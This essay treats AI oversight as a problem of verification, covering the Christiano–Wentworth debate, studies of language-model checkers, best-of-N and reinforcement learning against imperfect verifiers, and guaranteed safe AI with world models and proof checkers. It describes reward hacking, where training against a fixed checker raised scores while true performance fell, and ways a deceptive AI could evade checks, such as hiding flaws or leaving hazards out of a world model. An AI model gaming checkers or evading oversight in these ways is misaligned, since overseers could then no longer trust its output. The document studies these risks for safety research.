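Probability theory shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose the modeller thinks at first that the slow and fast models are equally probable, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The dye arrives after about a year. The probability of that result, called its likelihood, is 0.5 if the fast model is right and 0.01 if the slow one is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast model after the test, called its posterior, is

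(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.25 / 0.255 = 0.98

She has assumed that one of the two models must be right. Suppose instead that she reserves a prior of 0.2 for models nobody has conceived yet, leaving 0.4 for each of hers, and that the dye result has a likelihood of 0.5 under the unconceived models too. The posterior of the fast model is then

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.304 = 0.66

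The fast model is still fifty times as probable as the slow one, so the test has settled the comparison it was meant to settle. But the modeller has gone from near certainty about the fast model to odds of about two to one in its favour. With the same likelihoods, a reserve of 0.01 would give the fast model a probability of 0.96, and a reserve of 0.5 would give it 0.33.

Repeating the dye test would not help much. With a reserve of 0.2, the slow model's probability would soon approach zero, but the fast model's would never rise above 0.67, because each result would support it and the unconceived models equally. A result that the fast model predicts, and that would be very surprising otherwise, would help more. If the dye result had been only 0.01 likely under the unconceived models, the fast model's posterior would have been 0.97. This is why Whewell and Popper valued risky predictions. But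 nobody can calculate the likelihood of a result under a model that nobody has formulated, and she cannot learn from any test how large the reserve should have been.

One reply van Fraassen considered is that evolution has given people a talent for thinking of true theories. He answered that natural selection favoured ancestors who coped with their surroundings, which is no reason to expect a talent for theories about things nobody can observe. Another is that people have to act, and so must choose some theory. He accepted this but denied that it makes the best available theory probable. A town that must decide where to put its drinking well may sensibly use the fast model, but it should not treat 0.66 as 0.98.

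The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Richard Lipton, who wrote with De Millo) gave a stronger reply in 1993. Van Fraassen's argument grants that scientists are good at ranking the theories they have. Lipton argued that they could not be good at this unless the background theories they rely on were mostly true. Those background theories were once the best of some lot, so the lots can't all have been bad. The reply works well for the aquifer, where the modeller relies on laws of flow that engineers have used since the nineteenth century. It is weaker in a field with no such background, where someone who shares van Fraassen's doubts can deny that scientists rank theories as reliably.

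Lipton also pointed out that scientists can always complete a lot of hypotheses by adding the negation of one of them, since either the fast model is right or it isn't. But "the fast model is wrong" is the same as the reserve, and it makes no definite prediction about the dye.

Even when people can list every alternative their rules allow, the list can omit the right answer if the rules are wrong. A chemist could have drawn every arrangement of benzene's atoms that the bonding rules allowed, but the structure that chemists accept today wouldn't have been among them. The rules required every bond between two carbons to be single, double or triple, and benzene's carbon bonds are between single and double.

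### Darwin's missing alternative

Perhaps we can use the history of science to set the reserve, if no test can set it. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Since today's scientists are probably no better at this, he concluded, theories nobody has conceived probably fit the current evidence as well as the accepted ones do.

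His main examples come from the study of inheritance. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and form the next generation. On this theory a father's nose helps to produce his child's nose. Darwin doesn't seem to have considered that both noses might have a common cause, in hereditary material that is passed down the generations rather than produced by the father's body. That idea fitted what he knew about inheritance, and biologists later accepted it. When his cousin Francis Galton proposed a version of it in 1875, Darwin found it hard to follow.

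Galton had already tested whether gemmules travelled in the blood. He transfused blood from other breeds into silver-grey rabbits and bred from them, expecting mixed offspring if the blood carried gemmules. The young were pure silver-grey. Darwin answered that he had never said gemmules were in the blood. Even if he had accepted the result as a refutation, he would have learned only that his theory was wrong, and somebody would still have had to think of a better one.

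Several philosophers doubt that these cases tell us much about present science. Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that scientific methods have improved greatly since Darwin, so Darwin's failures are weak evidence about his successors. In the same year Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out that scientists have done most of their work in recent decades, and that their best-supported theories have hardly changed in that time. A sample of theories from the nineteenth century therefore leaves out most of the evidence. These are good reasons to make the reserve smaller than Stanford's cases suggest, but not to eliminate it. A theory may be stable because it is right or because nobody has looked hard for another. Stanford has argued that peer review and competition for grants now discourage scientists from looking.

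Others reply that later theories often keep the best parts of earlier ones. Biologists gave up gemmules but kept the idea that parents pass on some material that shapes their offspring. Stanford objects that people identify the successful parts only with hindsight. In 1868 Darwin had no reliable way to know which parts of his theory would last, and anyone who has to act on a theory needs to know that at the time.

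Stanford aims his argument mainly at fundamental theories about things far from ordinary observation, and it has less force for simpler questions. The permeability of the ridge is a number, so the modeller can consider every possible value without special insight, and measurements can narrow the range. But she might have left out a buried river channel that carries water past the drinking well in a month. To include the channel, she has to think of it or find it while drilling.

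## 2022 to 2026: is checking easier than producing for AI systems?

If somebody suggests the buried river channel to the aquifer modeller, she can drill a hole to check whether it is there. Paul Christiano, an American researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), hopes people can check what AI systems suggest in the same way. He thinks checking work is usually easier than doing it. If he is right, people can delegate work to systems they don't trust, including much of the research on how to make AI safe.

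John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees. He thinks that people who delegate work they couldn't do themselves usually get something worse than they realise.

### Programs that halt

In his short 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth questions the support that Christiano's view seems to get from computer science. He says P ≠ NP would imply only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

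He then gives an example of the opposite. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that only prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The proof resembles the argument about the lamp that shows whichever colour its predictor didn't expect. If a program H were always correct, somebody could write a program that uses H to predict whether it will itself halt, and then does the opposite.

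Christiano answers that people who delegate a task don't have to judge every possible program. He compares delegation to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. If someone brings a pile of 6.000001 inches, measuring whether it is high enough is hard, but asking for a taller one is easy. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts might receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. The customer doesn't need to work out whether it will ever stop, because he can ask for another.

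This works because one of the customer's two mistakes is much worse than the other. Accepting a program that runs forever is a failure, while rejecting one that halts only means he has to request another. He could, for example, accept only programs that have no loops and no parts that call themselves. Every program that passes this check halts, although many that fail it would halt too. Turing's proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out a cautious one like this.

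Programs without loops can't do very much. If nothing useful passes the check, the customer can go on asking forever. He could accept more programs by requiring a machine-checked proof with each one, but then he must be able to say exactly what he wants proved.

### Flaws that somebody else can point out

Wentworth replied that his example illustrates the wider difficulty of checking whatever a hostile producer sends. Christiano's customer sends back the programs he is unsure about, but he keeps faulty programs that look fine. A producer who wants to fool him will look for such programs.

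Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, since an attacker can concentrate on one place while a defender has to watch them all. But if someone claims to have found a hole, the claim is usually easy to check. People can therefore have AI systems look for flaws in another system's work. He said a better counterexample would be software with a hole that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out.

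Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. That is true, but it gives no reason to think they are common.

A more basic limitation of Christiano's proposal is that it is harder to show that there are no flaws than to confirm one. If the second system reports nothing, there may be nothing to find, or it may have missed something or be hiding what it found. People can test it by planting flaws and counting how many it reports, but a capable system may hide flaws in its own work better than people hide the ones they plant.

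### Fridges and moon landings

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as his fridge, he would find a flaw that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to do better. He expects alignment research by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

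He doesn't think a proof would help him choose a fridge. If an AI system proved that a certain fridge best served his long-term values, the proof would have to rely on assumptions about those values. He says he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are correct. This is Maurer's old problem of whether a specification is what the users wanted, except that here an AI system wrote the specification.

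A researcher who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Christiano's side says that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. Hidden faults in a fridge are a reason to stop buying fridges only if building a better one would be easier than finding the faults.

That is a good answer for someone buying a fridge, because a slightly disappointing fridge is still much better than none, but a worse one when a single undetected flaw could do great harm. Checking the design of a nuclear power station might take a hundredth of the work of producing it and still miss the flaw that causes an accident. So Christiano's side could be right that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth is right that the checks aren't good enough.

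The same disagreement had come up a year earlier, when johnswentworth (2023) published *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* One reader objected that no individual could design a whole iPhone, yet companies routinely delegate such work successfully. Another pointed out that the Apollo programme was hard to engineer but easy to judge, since anyone could see the astronauts land on the moon and return. Louis XV of France, by contrast, could not have obtained a smallpox vaccine by offering a prize, because nobody in his day had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

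In his reply, Wentworth gave the example of his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write an app for keeping track of his customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. Another reader noted that a customer can see those problems without knowing how to write code. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to know about code to choose a competent programmer.

The uncle could at least discover the bugs by using the app and then replace it, but a security hole may not show up until somebody exploits it. Christiano's optimism is most convincing for work whose faults appear early and do little damage. Wentworth expects people to get better at checking alignment research as they learn more about alignment, so he wants them to study it themselves before delegating the research.

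### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He calls this verifier's law and predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

The reason is a method called reinforcement learning. An AI system attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Wei lists five things that make a task easy to verify:

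- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Each check takes only seconds.
- It is possible to check many answers at once.
- The score closely follows the answer's true quality.
- The score shows how good an answer is, and not only whether it passes.

Programming can meet all five conditions if someone has written good tests. A computer can run thousands of programs on the same tests, and a program that passes seven out of ten is probably better than one that passes three. Wei's example of a bison and broccoli diet falls far short of the condition that checking be fast.

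Verifier's law is a rule of thumb, since Wei gives no units for how verifiable a task is. Recent progress fits it fairly well. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, note that the gains from reinforcement learning have been concentrated in mathematics, programming and formal proof, where reliable checks are easy to run.

If the law holds, AI's most impressive achievements will mostly be in tasks with good checks, so they will be poor evidence of how well AI does other tasks, for much the same reason Wentworth gave about NP. The law also doesn't cover qualities that the checker doesn't measure. For example, Wei says it takes a team years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly verify whether the site works. A visitor who sees the photographs load still can't tell whether an intruder could steal everyone's passwords.

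Preparing an answer key makes checking much more reliable, as Wei suggested. Chandak and colleagues had a large language model, DeepSeek v3, mark another model's answers to difficult mathematics problems. They measured how well its marks agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.72 without an answer key and 0.98 with one. Even a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters scored 0.97 with the key. But somebody must already know the answers to write a key, and people most want help with questions that nobody has answered yet.

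### Marking 1,860 steps of mathematics

Several groups have measured how well AI models check work without an answer key. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect, counting a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 AI models to judge the same solutions.

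Pandit and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct steps that a model accepts and the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. A model that accepts everything scores 50 per cent. GPT-5 did best with 86.5 per cent, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 per cent. Together with another reported score, this implies that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps and about 86 per cent of the incorrect ones. Other weak models also accepted nearly every step.

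Many of the mistakes were subtle. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human markers caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the proof. Models marked considerably better when they reasoned for longer. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises models for missing errors, gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among many quick judgments by a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, hardly helped.

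Pandit and colleagues also tested directly whether checking is easier than producing. They had each of the three models that wrote the solutions mark its own work, then compared the share of steps it had written correctly with the share it marked correctly. The share marked correctly was higher on nearly all problems and lower on a few. They find this somewhat encouraging, since a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

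The comparison makes checking look easier than it is, though. If a model writes a solution with six correct steps and four incorrect ones, it has written 60 per cent of the steps correctly. If it then accepts all ten when marking, it also marks 60 per cent correctly, without having checked anything. If it catches one of the four mistakes and rejects no correct steps, it reaches 70 per cent and so seems to check better than it writes. But it has missed three of the four mistakes, and one mistake is enough to invalidate a proof.

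### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how checking an answer depends on which model produced it. Each of 15 models (14 open models and GPT-4o) answered questions and judged the answers of all 15. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language.

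Models found it harder to spot errors in answers written by more capable models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' answers often contained contradictions, which are easy to see, whereas strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

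To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that the checker accepts every right answer. If a weak model gets 50 answers out of 100 wrong and the checker rejects 68 per cent of those, 16 wrong answers remain among the 66 it accepts. That is an error rate of 24 per cent, so checking has roughly halved the errors. If a strong model gets only 10 wrong and the checker rejects 17 per cent of those, the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, although the accepted answers are still more accurate than the weak model's.

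The checkers also rejected more of the right answers on harder problems, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. More capable checkers usually did better, but their balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent on hard mathematics problems, and the checkers did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems. This may be a limit of the models tested rather than of checking, since GPT-5, which wasn't among them, did much better on the competition problems in Hard2Verify.

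None of the models in either study was trying to deceive anyone, so the rates may be too favourable for a system that hides its flaws on purpose.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

The gap between checking and producing also exists for facts, and it changes with what a model is trained on. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it. During later training on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to state the invented ones but remained much better at recognising them.

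They then tested commercial models on real facts. GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, gave the right final score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When they showed it proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the right ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones, an average of 84 per cent. Guessing yes or no would average 50 per cent, while guessing a basketball score would almost never work. If we adjust for this by counting 50 per cent as zero, the model still scores 68 per cent for checking, compared with about 50 per cent for recall.

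Davidson and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two friends, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of one of these games. Alice is right. If the model judges each claim separately, it accepts only Alice's with probability

0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

and only Bob's with probability 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, and they are no wiser. When the model does pick one of them, it picks Alice about 97 per cent of the time. This is much better than asking it for the score, but it works only because Alice had already proposed the right one.

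For some facts, the models showed little or no gap between recalling and recognising. They could do neither with facts that had rarely appeared in their training data, and they could do both with facts that had appeared very often, such as recent closing values of the American stock market.

The gap could even reverse when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a new version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but often said yes to both the new and old answers when asked whether each was correct. Asking for the current answer therefore worked better than having the models check a proposed one. The commercial models had a milder form of this problem with pop charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position if it had held that position the week before or after.

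Christiano's plan has AI systems check one another, but a second system is less useful as a check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. On the stock-market figures, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Picking the best of many answers

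People often use a checker to choose among answers rather than to accept or reject a single one. In this method, called best-of-N, a model produces N answers, the checker scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. With a perfect checker, more answers can only help. Reddy and Karmakar work out what happens with an imperfect one.

Let G be an answer's true quality and P the score that the checker gives it. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. In the simplest case G and P together follow a bell-shaped (joint normal) distribution, and then

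G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is random noise that has nothing to do with P. The user picks the answer with the highest P. Because this choice depends only on the scores, the noise in the chosen answer is still zero on average. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

ρ × (the expected highest value of P among the N answers)

A perfect checker has ρ = 1, so using an imperfect one gives a fraction ρ of the perfect checker's gain. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is therefore 2.51 standard deviations with a perfect checker and 1.25 with a checker that has ρ = 0.5.

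The user can make up for a poor checker by generating more answers, but the number needed rises quickly as the checker gets worse. With a perfect checker, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a checker at ρ = 0.5, the user needs nearly 600 answers to do as well.

In this model the chosen answer keeps getting better as N grows, though more slowly. In practice it can get worse, because the noise may not be independent of the score. An answer can get a very high score because the checker is wrong about it, and the more answers the user generates, the more likely they are to include one like this.

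For example, suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the checker measures it perfectly. Suppose also that one answer in a thousand is worthless, but a flaw in the checker gives it a score just above 1. If the N answers include one of these, the checker picks it.

| Number of answers (N) | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average quality of the chosen answer |
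|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The correlation between score and quality in this example is 0.99, so the formula predicts almost all of a perfect checker's gain. That prediction is nearly right for 30 answers but completely wrong for 5,000, because the correlation describes how well the checker scores typical answers, while best-of-N depends on how well it scores the few answers it ranks highest.

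Reddy and Karmakar found the same rise and fall in an experiment with very short programs, each made of operations such as adding 1 or doubling. The task was to match the output of a hidden program on eight inputs. One checker ran each candidate program, while the other judged it by which operations it contained, without running it. With 2,048 candidates to choose from, the first checker's choice matched 83 per cent of the outputs on average. The second checker's results peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10 per cent at 2,048, barely better than the 8 per cent for a program picked at random.

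These experiments are small, and quality didn't always fall. In a larger version with longer programs, it levelled off. In another test, the correlation understated how useful the judges were. Language models' scores for programs had a correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality, but the models achieved 74 per cent of the possible gain when choosing among 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the best ones. Reddy and Karmakar also asked a language model to write answers that would fool the judge, and it failed. But selecting among honest answers produced some that the judge rated far too highly, so a checker can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

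Reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on a checker because training makes high-scoring answers more common. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed, learned checker, the model's scores rose, but its true performance, measured by running its programs, fell by 90 per cent. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes a paper in which researchers at the Chinese AI developer Qwen conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model being trained improves.

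One remedy is to keep correcting the checker with real results. Reddy and Karmakar repeated the training, but updated the checker with the results of running a tenth of the programs. The model's true performance was six times as high as with the fixed checker. This is practical for short programs because they run quickly, but with groundwater models it might take ten years to find out when the waste reaches the well.

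## 2024: guaranteed safe AI moves trust from the producer to the checker

An untrusted AI system has much less to exploit in a proof checker than in a learned checker, because a proof checker only applies a fixed set of rules. In guaranteed safe AI, people rely on an untrusted system only after a proof check, or a weaker check that still quantifies the risk.

### From an AI system to a certificate

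Three things go into the procedure that Dalrymple and colleagues describe: an AI system or one of its outputs, a world model, and a safety specification. The verifier works out whether the system meets the specification in every course of events that the world model allows. If so, it issues a certificate that other people can check. The guarantee can take several forms:

- a proof that the system will always meet the specification
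- a proven upper limit on the probability that it will violate the specification
- an estimate of such a limit, which approaches the right value as the computer spends more time on it

An estimate is the weakest of these. The program may still be far from the right value when somebody needs the answer, and, as with Gold's learner, there is no signal when it has settled on the right one. Dalrymple and colleagues allow estimates mainly when nobody can find a proof or define harm formally.

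"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for guarantees because testing covers only the situations that testers think to try. It notes that ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI systems with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. This comparison supports world models more than it supports proofs, since engineers had gained a better understanding of how bridges behave.

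### A tank in a storm

Suppose that a factory has a tank that holds 1,000 litres, and an AI system writes the program that controls its inlet valve. The specification is that the tank never overflows. An engineer supplies this world model:

- The tank starts empty.
- Water enters only through the inlet, at no more than 10 litres a second.
- A sensor measures the level correctly once a second.
- The valve takes 5 seconds to close.

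The AI system's program starts to close the valve as soon as a reading is 900 litres or more, and keeps it closed until somebody drains the tank. The proof that this is safe has three steps:

1. At the last reading before the valve starts to close, the level is below 900 litres.
2. The next reading comes a second later, and at most 10 litres enter in that time.
3. At most 50 more litres enter during the 5 seconds that the valve takes to close.

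So the level never passes

900 + (1 × 10) + (5 × 10) = 960 litres

The same calculation works for any other threshold. A threshold of 940 gives exactly 1,000 litres and passes, while 950 gives 1,010 and fails. Nobody needs to know how the AI system arrived at 900, or whether it was trying to flood the factory. A program that never opens the valve also passes, because an empty tank can't overflow, so the factory has to judge separately whether the program is useful.

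Suppose a storm sends another 20 litres a second off the roof into the tank's open top. The tank now takes in up to 30 litres a second, so it can go from 900 litres to 1,000 in 3.3 seconds, before the valve closes. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises, that water enters only through the inlet, is false.

If the engineer had included long storms in the world model, the verifier would have rejected every possible program, because closing the valve doesn't keep out the rain. The factory would then have known it needed a lid or an overflow pipe.

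Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of fault. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what can happen. By this standard the tank never had a proper guarantee, though the verifier could not detect that.

Overestimating the inflow reduces usable capacity. An engineer who isn't sure about the pump might assume that up to 30 litres a second can come through the inlet. The highest threshold that passes is then 820 litres, since 820 + 30 + 150 = 1,000. The factory loses 120 litres of capacity compared with the threshold of 940, but the guarantee depends less on the pump.

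### Three hundred lines of Python

Dalrymple and colleagues compare looking for a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, and say that a proof checker of a few hundred lines can recognise the needle. Two of them, Tegmark and Omohundro, had made the same argument a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023), using the example of Metamath, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

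Splitting a proof into parts makes the search for it much shorter. There are about 1.1 trillion candidates for a proof of 40 binary symbols, but only about 2.1 million in total for two proofs of 20 symbols each. The difficulty is knowing where to split the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to become good at this, because programmers usually have an informal argument for why each part of a program works, and that argument can guide the search.

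Guaranteed safe AI doesn't require the AI system that writes a program to be honest. Tegmark and Omohundro would let the system write both the program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the system doesn't write the proof checker.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a paper on mathematical logic, formalizes the value of a proof. "This system is safe" is a Π₁ statement, roughly a claim that something never happens, while "there is a proof that this system is safe" is a Σ₁ statement, a claim that something exists. A safety proof therefore lets others check that a system is safe, just as a certificate of primality lets them check that a large number is prime.

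However, some safe programs have no proof of safety, so a verifier must reject them, just as Christiano's customer rejects some programs that halt.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof exists that a computer has a safety property, there must be some way to violate that property, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is true in principle of a real computer, because it has finitely many states and somebody could check them all. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion states, and the only proof might be too long to write down. If researchers look for a proof and fail, that doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

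A system's origin affects whether anyone can find a certificate for it, though not whether that certificate is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They expect AI systems to translate what neural networks have learned into ordinary program code, and people to deploy that code. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes adapting the networks themselves to make them easier to verify. Under either approach, developers have to produce the system in a form that the verifier can handle.

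### What must be right without a check

Every guarantee has a trusted base, which is everything the procedure doesn't check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. For the tank, this includes the specification, the world model, the proof checker, and the computers that run the checker and the valve program.

The proof checker is probably the easiest of these to trust. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* lists four conditions for a safety proof to protect a deployed system, and the first is that the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a faulty proof. Soundness is also a claim that something never happens, but about a few hundred lines of code rather than a large AI system. Many people can read the whole program, and others can write their own checkers and compare the results. Dalrymple also wants the checker to be formally verified. Fetzer's objection still applies, since the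 computer that runs the checker could fail, but running it on several machines reduces that risk.

AI systems would do much of the remaining work. *Safeguarded AI* is the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Dalrymple calls the safeguard a gatekeeper, and he gives AI systems three jobs in building one:

- They help human experts to write the world model and the specification.
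- They search for proofs and write them out as certificates.
- After further training, they become the controllers that the proofs are about.

A planned demonstration might be a system that balances an electricity grid or manages a supply chain. Nobody would have to trust the AI system that writes the proofs, because the checker would catch a faulty proof. But the checker would not catch a faulty world model, so an AI system could get a dangerous valve program approved by leaving the roof out of the model. Dalrymple therefore requires teams of people to audit the models, which he calls the "root of trust" for the certificate. He also wants experts who aren't mathematicians to be able to read the language the models are written in.

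Tegmark and Omohundro write that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This holds only if the premises of the proof are true. One could prove from the engineer's premises that the tank could not overflow, but in the storm it overflowed in 3.3 seconds. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the gap between a physical system and its formal description, and they list limiting the resulting errors as an open problem.

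### Six levels of world model

In the July 2024 revision of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Who or what builds it | What vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the AI system's training data and design | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1 | A simulator whose workings nobody can read | Machine learning | At most, a record of correct predictions |
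| 2 | A system that generates models of causes and their probable effects | Machine learning | Tests of whether it finds models made by people credible enough |
| 3 | One or more models of causes and their probable effects | People, machine learning or both | A full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena | People or AI systems | A proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
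| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | Nothing needs to |

The tests at Level 2 use existing models, such as those in scientific papers. They could expose a system that had missed something well known, such as the time a valve takes to close. But if none of the published models of factory tanks included rain, the system could leave it out and still pass. This is van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot again, because passing shows only that the system accounts for ideas people already have.

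ARIA's plan corresponds to Level 3, since people audit the models. An audit of the tank model would take minutes, and an auditor who visited the factory might notice that the tank had no lid. An auditor who only read the model would find four premises, three of them true, and would have to ask where else water could come from to catch the false one.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that models written entirely by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would be at Level 4 or 5. This fits their own definitions badly. Epidemiologists write simulators by hand, but nobody has proved that these agree with the laws of physics, so by those definitions such a simulator belongs at Level 3 at best, once other experts have audited it.

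Level 5 would give the most safety, but it severely limits what a specification can cover. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove things about how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, it can prove that the valve program orders the valve to close whenever it receives a reading of 900 or more. That remains true in a storm or if the sensor is broken, but it doesn't show that the tank won't overflow. Overflow depends on the world outside the program, so guaranteeing against it requires a world model.

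### Sound abstraction

The proof at Level 4 has to show that a simplified model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one, meaning that it allows everything the detailed model allows. The simplified model may also allow behavior that never happens. This extra behavior makes the model more cautious than necessary, but it can't make a safety proof misleading, because the proof has to cover it too.

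Dalrymple and colleagues define the idea with a formula:

f ⨾ a ⪯ a ⨾ g

- f gives the probabilities of what the detailed system does next.
- g gives the same for the simplified model.
- a translates a detailed state into the simplified states that can stand for it.
- ⨾ means "and then", reading from left to right.
- ⪯ means that the simplified model must allow for everything on the left.

The left side gives the results of letting the detailed system take a step and then simplifying. The right side gives the results the model allows after one step from the simplified starting state. The abstraction is sound if, for every starting state, the right side includes every result on the left.

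In an example without probabilities, the detailed state of the tank is its exact volume of water, and the simplified state is that volume rounded down to a multiple of 10 litres. In the simplified model, the rounded volume stays the same or rises by 10 each second while the valve is open. If the tank contains 437 litres and 6 more enter in one second, the detailed system moves to 443, which rounds down to 440. Rounding first gives 430, from which the simplified model allows 430 or 440. Since 440 is one of these, this step passes, and so does every other step with an inflow of 10 litres or less.

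In the storm, 30 litres can enter in a second. The detailed system then moves from 437 to 467 litres, which rounds down to 460. The model doesn't allow this change, so it is not a sound abstraction of a tank that is open to the rain.

To prove soundness, though, somebody must already have a formal model of the detailed system. The proof only compares one model with another, so it would have succeeded if the engineer had left the storm out of both. The detailed model therefore needs some other support.

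At Level 4 the detailed model is physics, which scientists have tested far more severely than anyone will ever test a model of a tank. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. For example, they say physicists' ignorance of how gravity works at the quantum scale seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. They would add a requirement to the specification that the system stay within those domains.

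Proponents of guaranteed safe AI acknowledge that even perfect laws of physics would not be enough to guarantee safety. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends partly on the state of human cells, which people have to find out by observation. Similarly, the laws of physics govern how rain runs off a roof, but an engineer has to inspect the site to learn which tank the roof drains into.

The calculations would also be immense. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models in layers to reduce the work, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Each layer would be a sound abstraction of the one below, so nobody would have to calculate the movement of every atom in the tank.

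### Small errors over many steps

A model that is occasionally wrong can still support a useful guarantee, provided that people know how often it is wrong. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, there is a probability of at most ε that the world does something the model doesn't allow. Then the probability that the model stays right for n steps in a row is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Dalrymple and colleagues use this bound to show how errors accumulate. If ε is 0.0001 and there are 10,000 steps, it gives

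(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 0.37

A model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time might therefore have little more than a one-in-three chance of being right at every step. If ε is 0.000001, the bound rises to 0.99.

At one step a second, the tank goes through 10,000 steps in less than three hours. A year has about 31.5 million steps, so the factory would need an ε of about one in three billion to have a 99 per cent chance that the model stays right all year.

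A bound of 0.37 is the lowest probability of staying within the model that is consistent with ε. It doesn't mean that the tank has a 63 per cent chance of overflowing, because leaving the model isn't always harmful. For instance, a short storm while the tank is nearly empty would break a premise of the proof without causing an overflow.

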